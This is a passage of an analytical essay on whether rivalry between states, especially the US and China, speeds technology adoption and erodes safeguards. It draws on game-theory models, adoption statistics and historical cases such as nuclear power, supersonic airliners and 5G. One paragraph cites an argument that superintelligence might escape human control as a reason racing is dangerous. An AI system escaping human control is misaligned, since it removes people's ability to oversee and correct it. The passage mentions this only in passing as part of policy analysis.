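The two games differ only in whether a government does better by hurrying when its rival is careful. In the prisoner's dilemma it does, so it hurries even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. In the stag hunt it should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful, and should hurry otherwise. Beliefs about the rival therefore affect the best choice only in the stag hunt. In that game, an official who convinces colleagues that China will never slow down may start a race, while inspections and credible promises may prevent one by making it easier to believe that the rival will be careful.

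*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's score is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ (psi) measures rivalry. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a country that pauses for safety lowers its score, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. But the pause lowers the country's own capability by the same amount whatever ψ is, so a country that didn't care about its rival (ψ = 0) would have just as strong a reason to skip the work. The result follows from the assumption that countries value capability and leave safety out of the score, and it doesn't require rivalry.

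*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is closer to a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, than to a prisoner's dilemma. Superintelligence might escape human control, and building it might start a war or upset a country's own political system. If these dangers are large enough, even the winner would rather that nobody had built it. Both countries could then settle on restraint, or both on racing, and neither would want to change course alone. Whether they are in this position depends on how dangerous their leaders believe the technology to be. A president who expects superintelligence to be safe and decisive would see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

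A race can contain both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Stafford and colleagues report something similar within a single model, in which states with a moderate incentive to trade safety for performance hold back if and only if they expect the other state to do so.

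The length of the race also matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a version of Han's game in which two reckless players earn 2 each per round and two careful ones earn 1. Players who look only one round ahead face no dilemma, because recklessness is better for both. Over the whole race, however, two careful players get 59 each, while two reckless ones expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the risk of disaster over the whole race. Once that risk exceeds about 13 per cent, both would be better off careful. A government that looks only as far as the next product launch may therefore not see that both sides would gain from caution.

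### What changes when the race is to adopt

The standard models fit a contest to build the first superintelligence, or some military uses of AI, better than they fit the use of AI in hospitals and factories. They assume a single winner, a disaster that harms everyone, and a trade-off between safety and speed. When a country adopts medical software, for example, it usually bears most of the harm if the software is bad, the benefits arrive over many years, and testing may persuade more doctors to use it.

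The table shows how changing each assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' two-team model, one at a time, affects the safety level that a leader with a lead of 0.2 can maintain.

| Assumption | e = 0.4 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| A failure harms only the country that caused it | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Coming second costs a quarter as much | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| The first 0.6 of safety work costs no speed | 0.80 | 0.80 |

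Suppose instead that a failure harms only the leader's country and leaves the rival free to finish its own AI carefully, which is worth 1 to the rival. Second place is then worth s(1 − e) + (1 − s), or 1 − se, and the highest level of safety the leader can maintain without being overtaken becomes (1 + D)/(1 + e). The rival has less reason to cut corners because it gains if the leader fails.

But the pressure to take risks remains even when a disaster would mainly hurt the state that deployed the technology. Stafford and colleagues also examine this case and find that their main results still hold. States no longer rush to win before the other side causes a disaster, but they still take risks because they dislike losing. In Han and colleagues' model, when the prize is close, it makes little difference whether a disaster hurts only the reckless player or both, because a careful player who meets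 a reckless one has already lost the prize and has little else to lose.

Even when harm stays within a country, it may not affect the person who made the decision. If a minister gets the credit for a fast launch and patients suffer from its errors years later, the minister may cut corners with or without a foreign rival.

Gains spread over years weaken the pressure in a different way. In a race for a single prize the loser gets nothing, but a country that adopts factory robots a year late still gets most of the benefits. The table represents this by dividing hostility by four. At e = 0.4, the leader would then lose so little by coming second that it can choose complete safety. This assumption fits Ding's account of adoption as taking decades. It fits less well if the first country to adopt also sets technical standards that everyone else has to follow, or if early users produce data that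 keep its products ahead.

The last row of the table drops part of the safety-speed trade-off by assuming that the first 0.6 of safety work wins enough trust to make up for the time it takes. Because the rival then gains no speed by going below 0.6, the leader can spend its whole lead of 0.2 on safety beyond that point, however hostile the two sides are. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits trust, although public trust could affect how long the race takes.

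*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds trust to a model of AI developers and their users. Some users adopt a product without checking it, some never adopt it, and others check it and stop using it if it proves unsafe. Suppose a developer earns 4 each time someone uses its product, safety costs it 1, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.5. A safe product then earns 3 per round. Over ten rounds, an unsafe one earns an average of 3.5 per round from each user who never checks, but only 0.35 from each user who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. An unsafe product is therefore more profitable than a safe one only among users who adopt without checking.

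In the long run, the model settles into one of three states: users reject unsafe AI, widely adopt unsafe AI, or widely adopt safe AI. Bashir and colleagues find that wide adoption of safe AI requires penalties larger than the extra cost of safety, and users who can afford to check at least occasionally. A government that removes the penalties to beat a rival might therefore still get rapid adoption, but of unsafe products, and it could lose that adoption if enough users then notice the faults.

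The weak point in the argument that safety always helps adoption is that testing builds trust only if users can tell a tested product from an untested one. A hospital with its own specialists may be able to, but a patient using a chatbot at home probably can't, and a soldier ordered to use a system has no choice about adopting it.

Users who can't check whether an AI system is safe depend on a regulator to do so. In the model in *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), users don't adopt AI systems they distrust, and safe development and trust emerge only if regulators have an incentive to do their work well. Governments can provide that incentive by recognising and rewarding good regulators, and users can provide it by basing their trust on how effective the regulator is. A government that cites a race with a rival to punish its regulators for delay removes the first incentive, and users who notice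 may stop trusting products that the regulator has approved.

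## Statistics on rivalry and the speed of adoption

Game theory can explain why a rival might make a government hurry, but it can't show how much faster technology spreads as a result. Political scientists have therefore used decades of data on railways, telephones, tractors and other technologies to test whether countries adopted technology faster when they competed harder with each other.

### Why governments block new technology

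Governments usually slow a new technology because someone has asked them to. Existing industries lobbied against railways in the nineteenth century and against ride-hailing apps in the twenty-first. Workers fear for their jobs and consumers worry about safety. The people who would gain are often less organised, because nobody yet knows how large the gains will be.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain why rulers may also block technology to protect their own power. New industries create new fortunes and centres of power, which makes rulers more likely to be replaced. Rulers seldom block development when they face strong political competition or are so entrenched that nothing threatens them. Those who block it face little competition but could still lose power, and they are more likely to block it when they have more to lose, such as income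 from land. A foreign threat may weaken this motive, since a ruler who keeps the country backward risks losing it to an invader.

This argument fits the Chinese Communist Party's controls on chatbots better than it fits American rules on medical software. The party's controls protect its hold on power, so it could in principle relax them out of fear of the United States. The argument doesn't apply to a health regulator who demands a trial because she is worried about patients.

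### A lobbying model with a foreign threat

Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, combine lobbying and foreign threats in one model. Firms that would lose from a new technology offer the government rewards (money, votes or endorsements) for blocking it, and consumers who would gain offer rewards for supporting it. The government then chooses a level of support, s, between 0 and 1. At low values it actively blocks the technology, and higher values lead to more adoption.

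The country may then get into a dispute with a foreign state, whose strength depends on chance. If one side is much stronger, the other backs down. If they are closely matched, both escalate, and the technology the country has adopted improves its chance of winning. A defeat hurts everyone in the country, including the firms that lobbied against the technology.

In equilibrium, the government chooses the value of s that maximises 3V + f + c. V is the security the country gains from supporting the technology, f is the technology's value to firms, which is negative, and c is its value to consumers. Security counts three times because the government values it directly and the firms and consumers each factor it into the rewards they offer the government.

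As an invented example, suppose that government support of s for a technology costs firms 2s² and gains consumers s. Without a foreign threat, the government maximises s − 2s² and chooses s = 0.25. If a threat makes support worth an extra 0.2s to each of the three parties, the government maximises 1.6s − 2s² and chooses s = 0.4. Support rises because the government wants more security and because firms offer less to block the technology, since a defeat would hurt them too.

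A government in this model can raise s by paying for a railway or by abolishing a safety standard. Milner and Solstad list "prohibitive safety standards" among the barriers governments create, along with import restrictions and monopolies. Even if foreign threats speed up adoption as they describe, the model does not show whether governments do it by promoting technology or by regulating it less.

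### Two centuries of data

Milner and Solstad test the model on 20 technologies in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. The technologies include telegrams, ships, railways, tractors, electricity, cars, computers, mobile phones and cash machines. For each one, they calculate how fast units per person grew each year. They stop counting a technology once the country that uses it most starts to use less, so that a country doesn't appear backward for sending fewer telegrams after it installs telephones.

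They measure competition by system concentration, a score from 0 to 1 for how unequally states divide power. They assume that states compete less when a few of them hold most of the power. A state's power is the average of its shares of the world's population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use.

Countries adopted technology faster when power was more evenly spread. The main model has 82,567 observations, each for one technology in one country in one year, and its coefficient on the concentration of power is −0.336. A fall of one standard deviation in concentration (about 0.04) goes with growth in the number of units per person that is about 1.3 percentage points higher (0.04 × 0.336), or 5.6 per cent a year instead of the average 4.26. At the higher rate, the number of units per person doubles in about twelve and a half years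 instead of about sixteen and a half.

The result holds for European and non-European countries separately, and for the twentieth century alone. It also holds when Milner and Solstad drop steel and energy from the measure of power. Steelmaking and electricity are among the 20 technologies, so adopting them could otherwise affect the measure of power as well as the measure of adoption.

But the 82,567 observations contain fewer than 200 different concentration scores, because every country has the same score in a given year, and this makes the evidence weaker. The scores also change slowly, as did many other things over the two centuries. When Milner and Solstad average all countries and technologies into one figure a year, concentration alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in the pace of adoption. Adding one other trend, the average level of democracy in the world, shrinks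 the coefficient on concentration from −0.352 to −0.225. Cheaper shipping and lower tariffs could also have sped up adoption, but the main models include neither.

Milner and Solstad also use Granger tests to check which change came first. These tests measure whether one variable's past values improve a forecast of another variable based on its own past. Past concentration improved forecasts of adoption, using from one to four years of history, but past adoption did not improve forecasts of concentration. With one year of history, the test statistic was 17.7 for concentration predicting adoption and 0.8 for the reverse. Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

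The Granger tests make it less likely that adoption caused the changes in concentration, but a third event could have caused both. The world wars are an obvious candidate, since concentration jumped after them while many countries were rebuilding. When Milner and Solstad control for the five years after each world war, the link between concentration and adoption becomes slightly stronger, so rebuilding does not seem to explain it.

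The effect takes years to build up. Milner and Solstad's *Online Appendix* reports a model that controls for the previous year's growth in adoption. Its coefficients imply that a fall of one standard deviation in concentration adds about 0.26 percentage points to growth in the first year and, if the fall lasts, about 1.4 points eventually. About half of the eventual increase comes in the first three years. If AI follows the same pattern, statistics from the first few years of a rivalry will understate its full effect.

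### Sweden's railways

Milner and Solstad use the first Swedish railways to show how a foreign threat can change policy. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament debated state funding for railways and refused it. Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen tried and failed to build them with private money in 1845 and again in 1847–48. The government had already lost money on canals, large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation, and some opponents argued that railways would spread cholera.

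The Crimean War, in which Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire fought Russia, broke out in October 1853. Swedish politicians worried less about a direct attack than about the war's indirect consequences. Parliament met in late November and soon agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The government gave a navy colonel, Nils Ericson, wide powers to plan the main lines with defence in mind, and the first opened later in the decade. By the early 1870s, the government was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on railways.

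Everyone in the parliamentary debate already knew that railways could move troops, so a new discovery about their military use can't explain the decision. The timing fits a foreign threat better than a change in concentration, which had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. By Milner and Solstad's estimate, a fall of that size would add less than half a percentage point a year to the growth of a technology. A simpler explanation is that a war had broken out nearby, but the United States and China are not at war.

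The Swedish government also overcame opposition mainly by spending money. Legislators overrode a public health objection, but the claim about cholera was an argument against having railways at all, not a proposal to make them safer. Sweden could have built its railways quickly and still inspected them strictly.

### From many powers to two

The measure of competition in these statistics is badly suited to a contest between two countries. The formula for system concentration is

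√[(sum of squared shares − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)],

where each share is one state's part of the world's power and n is the number of states. If two states out of four have half each, the squared shares add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The score is then √[(0.5 − 0.25)/0.75], or 0.58.

The table compares this with other ways of dividing power among four states. Its last column shows an alternative measure from the appendix, the number of possible coalitions of great powers that hold at least half of all great-power resources and have no unnecessary members. More such coalitions mean more competition.

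| Shares of power | Concentration | Possible coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.36 | 4 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 2 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 1 |

Two equal rivals with no other powers score almost the same as one dominant state, although most people would see fierce rivalry in the first case and none in the second. Actual scores were lower, ranging from 0.22 to 0.42 over the period, because the world has many more states.

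Milner and Solstad treat a world of two superpowers as concentrated and therefore less competitive. They suggest that superpowers are easier for others to predict, and that two superpowers can cooperate to keep technology from spreading, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. They present their findings as a reason to prefer a world in which many states share power to one dominated by one or two.

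China's rise lowers the concentration of power if China takes share only from a dominant United States, and the theory then predicts faster adoption. Concentration rises if both countries gain share from other countries. For example, shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15 give a concentration of 0.24, while shares of 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.47. The American and Chinese leads in AI look more like the second case, for which the theory predicts slower adoption. But the power index doesn't count computing power or skilled engineers. China scores high on it because it has 1.4 billion people and makes about half the world's steel, regardless of how widely it uses AI.

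The Cold War is the closest historical match in the data to the US-China rivalry. In a version of the model that includes the Cold War as a separate factor, adoption was 1.8 percentage points a year slower in that period than at other times, after allowing for concentration. This counts against the idea that a contest between two powers speeds up adoption everywhere. But it doesn't show that the superpowers themselves were slow, because the figure is an average over all countries, and dozens of poor countries became independent in those years.

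Milner and Solstad's model gives a reason to expect the pressure to adopt AI to be stronger in the US and China than elsewhere. In the model, extra technology helps a country most in a dispute with an opponent of about equal strength, because a much stronger country will win anyway and a much weaker one will back down. Washington and Beijing could therefore be under strong pressure to adopt AI even if world power is highly concentrated. The statistics can't confirm this, because concentration doesn't distinguish the countries in a contest from those outside it. The estimate for major powers alone is also imprecise. With a 95 per cent margin of error, a fall of one standard deviation in concentration could add between 0.2 and 1.9 percentage points a year to their adoption.

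### Closer measures of rivalry

Some versions of the model also include the yearly change in military spending by a country's neighbours and by the great powers, with closer great powers counting for more. This is a better measure of the threat to a particular country, but its coefficient is only 0.001. If that spending doubled within a year, adoption would grow about 0.07 percentage points faster. Even a one-standard-deviation change, which is enormous for this variable, goes with only about 0.24 points, less than a fifth of the effect of concentration. These figures are rough because the published coefficient has only one significant digit. In some of the appendix's alternative models, the effect disappears or turns slightly negative.

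The spending measure may understate the effect of real threats because it treats allies and enemies alike. American rearmament, for example, counts as a threat to Canada. But the claim about China requires evidence that a specific rival speeds up adoption, and the study's evidence for that is much weaker than its main result suggests.

The results for different types of technology also fit the military explanation poorly. Milner and Solstad expect a stronger link for technologies that would help a country in a conflict. The link becomes about 20 per cent stronger when they leave out televisions and cash machines, but nearly 40 per cent stronger when they leave out transport technologies other than railways, even though armies depend on trucks, ships and aircraft.

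Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019), in *Education and Military Rivalry*, study military threats more directly, but their subject is education. They find that countries under military threat invest more in education. The pattern remains when they instead measure the threat by rivalries in a country's neighbourhood, and their data also support a related prediction about physical infrastructure. According to their 2014 draft, the data cover the previous 150 years in Europe and the period since the Second World War in a larger set of countries.

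If Ding is right that technologies spread where many ordinary engineers know how to use them, a government that responded to a rival by training more people would speed up adoption without weakening any rule. Aghion and colleagues also find that democracies invest less in education than other countries, all else being equal, but increase that investment more in response to military threats. By analogy, rivalry might speed adoption more in the United States than in China, but this is only a guess, since competition over AI is a different kind of threat from a hostile army in a neighboring country.

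Neither study measures safety. Milner and Solstad count a car the same way whether or not it has seat belts, so their results can't show that countries gave up safeguards to adopt technology faster.

### How widely people use AI now

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 per cent of them used AI between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. In health care and social assistance, it rose from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent.

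Earlier figures are not comparable because the survey question changed. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that the question originally covered only the use of AI in "producing goods or services". Since November 2025 it has covered any business function, so a factory that uses AI only to write advertisements now counts. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), charts the results by firm size. Just before the change, between 7 and 13 per cent of firms in each size group used AI. By October 2026, on the new question, the share was 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 per cent among those with 20 to 49.

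Estimates of US AI adoption depend on whether researchers count firms or workers, because large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. When researchers asked people directly in November 2025, about 41 per cent said they used generative AI for work (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026).

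*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. Yet the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, so a firm can count as an adopter long before AI changes how it works.

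A widely quoted official figure for China counts people rather than firms. The China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the country's internet statistics, reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 36.5 per cent of the population. *How many Americans are using AI* (USAFacts, 2026) cites a US Census household survey from the same month that put AI use at 57 per cent, so the United States appears to be far ahead.

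But the American survey counted respondents as users if anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months. If every household had two adults, each with an independent 35 per cent chance of using AI, 58 per cent of households would include a user (1 − 0.65²). People who live together tend to have similar habits, so the true American rate was probably higher than 35 per cent, but the two surveys don't show how far ahead the United States was.

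Chinese officials who have to meet adoption targets also have a reason to count doubtful cases as adoption. A fair comparison would require asking firms of the same sizes in both countries the same question, and separating occasional chatbot use from use that changes how people work.

Even a perfect comparison would not show how much of the growth came from rivalry. The share of American firms using AI rose by about 42 per cent in eleven months, roughly ten times the average yearly growth in Milner and Solstad's data. Use of a new technology usually grows fast at first because it starts from almost nothing. If competition with China added another 1.3 percentage points a year, nobody could separate that from the effects of better models and lower prices.

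### What regulation does to adoption

Governments that loosen rules to beat a rival assume the rules were slowing adoption. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbying against new technologies accounts for half the observed variation in how they spread. But the estimate covers every way of blocking a technology, including import restrictions and monopolies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safety rules.

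American states could provide a better test because they have passed different AI laws at different times. A researcher could measure how quickly firms adopted AI before and after a law took effect, and compare that change with the change at similar firms in states without such a law. The figures that business groups use in the debate over preemption are projections rather than comparisons of this kind. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of its AI law. The projection was made before the law was due to take effect.

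A much larger figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that federal preemption of state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 and help the country "beat China in the AI race".

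Of the $600 billion, $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Trevor Wagener, the group's chief economist, starts with a forecast by Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. That would be worth about $660 billion in that year. He assumes the gain builds up gradually, counts 17.3 per cent of each year's gain as federal revenue, and adds up the annual amounts.

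The forecast covers AI's whole effect on output, with or without preemption, so Wagener is wrong to credit all of the gain to preemption. Doing so in effect assumes that AI would add nothing to output by 2035 if states kept their laws. By his count, states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, yet the share of firms using AI rose by two-fifths over the following months.

The remaining $39 billion comes from cheaper consultants and other professional services. For this part, Wagener assumes, without citing evidence, that preemption would increase the use of AI by 20 per cent. If he had applied the same 20 per cent to the tax revenue, it would have been about $112 billion instead of $561 billion.

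Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the total at no more than $269 billion. The later version's total is more than twice as large, even though it uses a lower forecast of AI's effect on growth. The earlier version counted the same gain in output, about $120 billion, in every year of the decade, while in the later one the gain rises to about $660 billion a year by 2035. This change in the arithmetic caused the increase, not anything about state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The calculation leaves out any harm that the state laws might prevent.

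## Earlier technology races: nuclear power, supersonic airliners, 5G and vaccines

Historians, archives and court judgments on earlier technologies provide the best evidence of which safeguards governments gave up to get a technology into use, because adoption statistics don't record this. Officials thought they were racing a foreign rival to build civil nuclear power, supersonic airliners, 5G phone networks and COVID-19 vaccines. These technologies have little else in common, so it is useful to ask the same questions about each: who invoked the rival, which rule the government changed, whether people used the technology sooner, and what happened to safety.

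### Civil nuclear power

The US government hurried to develop nuclear power in the early 1950s mainly because it feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would get ahead, according to Walker and Wellock (2010) in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*. The country did not urgently need the electricity. In 1953 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, described a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would move closer to Moscow if the Soviets won it. Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act the following year. Walker and Wellock, who wrote as historians at the agency that now regulates American reactors, say Congress acted mostly to keep the country's technological lead and prestige.

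The Act let private companies build reactors, and it required the AEC both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from it. In its early years the AEC usually put promotion first. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers concluded that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. That August the commissioners granted a construction permit anyway, by three votes to one, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that "we are doing something that we ordinarily would not do", and explained that waiting might delay a very important programme.

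Murray cast the vote against, even though he had given the speech about the race, which shows that an official could believe in the race and still refuse the risk. He had also told Congress the safety advisers' views, which the AEC then tried to keep confidential. The majority also had domestic reasons to hurry. Many Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build reactors itself, and the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was anxious to show that private companies could build them. Trade unions challenged the permit in court, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without known harm to anyone outside the plant.

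In 1957 Congress changed a more important rule, on liability for reactor accidents. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry but far less than a serious accident might cost. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government helped. The Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's liability to the total of $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, since nobody could reliably estimate the damage from an accident.

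If an accident had caused $2 billion of damage, the victims would have had no claim on the industry for the remaining $1.44 billion, although Congress could have voted them more. A company that will not pay for the worst accidents has less reason to prevent them. But without the Act, a utility would have gone bankrupt long before it paid $2 billion, so the Act probably gave victims more. Anderson also used the bill to strengthen safety reviews. The bill gave the outside advisers permanent legal status, made their reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them to get the insurance.

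The subsidies and the liability limit probably brought the first reactors into use sooner. Companies did not expect quick profits, and General Electric's threat suggests that some would have waited without this help, although a company asking for help has reason to exaggerate. But by 1962 the AEC could cite only six sizeable private reactors in operation, and none of the reactors then running or being built could compete with coal on price.

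Mass adoption came later, and competition between American companies did more to cause it than competition with Moscow. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on it, to win customers. Westinghouse made similar offers. Utilities also worried about the cost of cleaning up coal smoke, and could sell spare power to each other more easily than before. They ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967.

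The AEC could not keep up with these orders. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. Most of the new plants were also at least four times as large as any running when the boom began. In larger reactors, a melted core might break through the containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public, so safety now depended on emergency cooling. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped without reaching the core. The AEC, which had been moving money from safety research to breeder reactors, tried to keep the results quiet, even from Congress.

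By this time the AEC was protecting an existing industry and a breeder programme it valued for energy supply. But the original race had helped to create an agency with two conflicting jobs, and the conflict outlasted the fear of Soviet reactors. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of the new law requiring environmental reviews. On 11 October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed the act that split the agency, and its successors, including a separate safety regulator, opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Critics had long demanded the split, but President Richard Nixon had asked for it partly to speed up licensing during the oil crisis.

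The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 melted about half of a reactor's core. The containment held, and almost none of the radioactive iodine escaped, but around 144,000 people left their homes. For the first time, a poll found that more Americans opposed building new reactors than supported it. American utilities had placed their last orders in 1978, before the accident, so it is weak evidence that early haste eventually stopped adoption. But Walker and Wellock show that the AEC's handling of safety had been eroding public trust since the late 1960s, and that its double role made the damage worse.

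### Supersonic airliners

Britain and France announced in November 1962 that they would build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. Najeeb Halaby, who ran the US Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), had wanted an American supersonic transport (SST) since taking office. According to *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982), he immediately made Concorde the centre of his campaign. He told President John F. Kennedy that the United States would lose more than 50,000 jobs if Concorde succeeded, and that a future president might have to travel in a foreign aircraft. Kennedy took the contest personally and told Halaby more than once that he would beat the French president, Charles de Gaulle.

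Pan American, the leading American airline, then let officials know that it was about to order six Concordes, although it really wanted a larger and faster American plane. Kennedy announced an American programme on 5 June 1963, the day after the order became public. He acknowledged that competition from across the Atlantic had spurred the decision, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. Few cases offer better evidence that rivalry changed a policy, since the government acted within months of a rival's announcement and the president gave the rival as a reason.

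Some of Kennedy's officials doubted the race was worth running. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, part of its published diplomatic records, says the department asked American ambassadors in key countries how people there would react. George Kennan, then ambassador to Yugoslavia, replied that whether Americans could fly to Paris in two hours or six was a matter of "supreme unimportance". The department advised building a safe and commercially viable plane without shortening the schedule to win the race.

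Two financiers whom Kennedy had asked to review the costs, Eugene Black and Stanley Osborne, reached a similar conclusion in December 1963. They called it technically and economically dangerous to tie the American schedule to Concorde's. They thought a better aircraft that arrived two or three years later could still win most of the market. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, took over as the main decision maker in 1964 and agreed with them. The director of the CIA told McNamara's committee to be very sceptical of British and French forecasts.

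In the second half of 1965 the FAA, under new leadership, again presented Concorde as a threat. It told the committee that the country had to assume Concorde would succeed, and circulated an "intelligence summary" reporting that the aircraft was on schedule and its technical systems were free of problems. By November the committee was describing Concorde as a possible "serious competitive threat". The American view of Concorde had changed much more than the aircraft itself. In Horwitch's account, concern about Concorde was partly sincere and partly a product of lobbying by the FAA, which stood to run the programme.

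Officials also misunderstood why their rivals kept going. Stephen Enke, an economist who worked for McNamara, travelled to London and Paris in January 1966. He reported that the French saw Concorde as a matter of national pride, while the British expected to lose money and stayed in largely so that France would not veto their entry to the Common Market. He thought it was a good time to explore slowing Concorde and the American programme by the same proportion, an option that an American who assumed Britain was racing to dominate aviation would not have considered.

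Horwitch calls foreign competition a "shield" because supporters of the American programme could always point to Concorde when their other arguments failed. He thinks the programme might have collapsed long before 1971 without that competition. But by 1971 the objections included the cost, the noise, possible damage to the ozone layer and the sonic boom, the bang a supersonic aircraft makes along its whole path. In 1964 the FAA flew military jets over Oklahoma City to test the public's tolerance of the booms, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with them.

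On 18 March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to end funding for the American supersonic airliner, and six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it. Nixon had telephoned a wavering senator to plead for the plane, according to Time's *How the SST Died*. When his administration tried to revive the project in May, the Senate refused by 58 to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 were both flying by then, so fear of falling behind was evidently not enough to save the American plane.

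Senator Barry Goldwater predicted that within ten years the United States would no longer lead the world in building airliners. But Pan American and TWA dropped their options on Concorde in 1973, according to American Heritage's *A couple of big mistakes in developing our own SST turned out to save us from commercial disaster*. Only British Airways and Air France bought Concorde, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. The article suggests that the American programme might have survived if it had been further along, with more money already spent and more jobs at stake. If so, domestic interests would have saved a programme that foreign competition had failed to save.

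Throughout the contest, the government spent money but waived no aircraft safety standards. The case therefore shows that rivalry can start a subsidy without sustaining it, but it provides little evidence on whether rivalry weakens regulation. The US did ban civilian supersonic flights over its land in 1973, but by then it had no supersonic airliner of its own to protect, so the ban mainly hurt Concorde.

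### 5G networks

In the 5G race, the rival was China. President Trump said in April 2019 that America must win the race. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies, had already been removing rules to speed up construction. Engineers expected 5G to need hundreds of thousands of "small cells", low-powered transmitters that companies attach to poles and rooftops much closer together than ordinary phone masts.

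In March 2018 the FCC exempted most small cells from federal reviews of their effects on the environment and on historic places, including sites sacred to Native American tribes. It kept its limits on human exposure to radio waves, the rule that most directly protected health. In a separate order that September, it limited the fees that local governments could charge for small cells and the time they could take to decide on applications.

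Tribes, preservation groups and an environmental organisation sued over the March order, and in August 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the exemption. Pillard (2019) wrote for the court in *United Keetoowah Band of Cherokee Indians in Oklahoma v. Federal Communications Commission* that the FCC had not justified its decision. The FCC had compared small cells to pizza boxes and Wi-Fi routers, but its order allowed companies to build new 50-foot towers for them. The FCC expected that 5G could require 800,000 small cells by 2026. If a fifth of them needed new structures, as one company estimated, that would mean up to 160,000 towers.

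The FCC also argued that reviews seldom found any harm, since only 0.3 or 0.4 per cent of requests to tribes led to a finding of actual or possible damage. Pillard replied that 0.4 per cent of 800,000 is 3,200 sites, and that the rate was low partly because of the reviews. When a tribe warned a company about a burial ground, the company often moved the transmitter, and the case then counted as one without harm. People often misjudge safety rules in this way, because a rule that prevents accidents also makes them look rare.

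The FCC had also exaggerated the burden it was removing. It had long excused most equipment on existing structures from individual review, under conditions that kept the risk low. For example, companies could put small antennas on some historic buildings if they disguised them and did no lasting damage. The March order mainly removed the review of new construction, which the FCC had considered more likely to cause harm.

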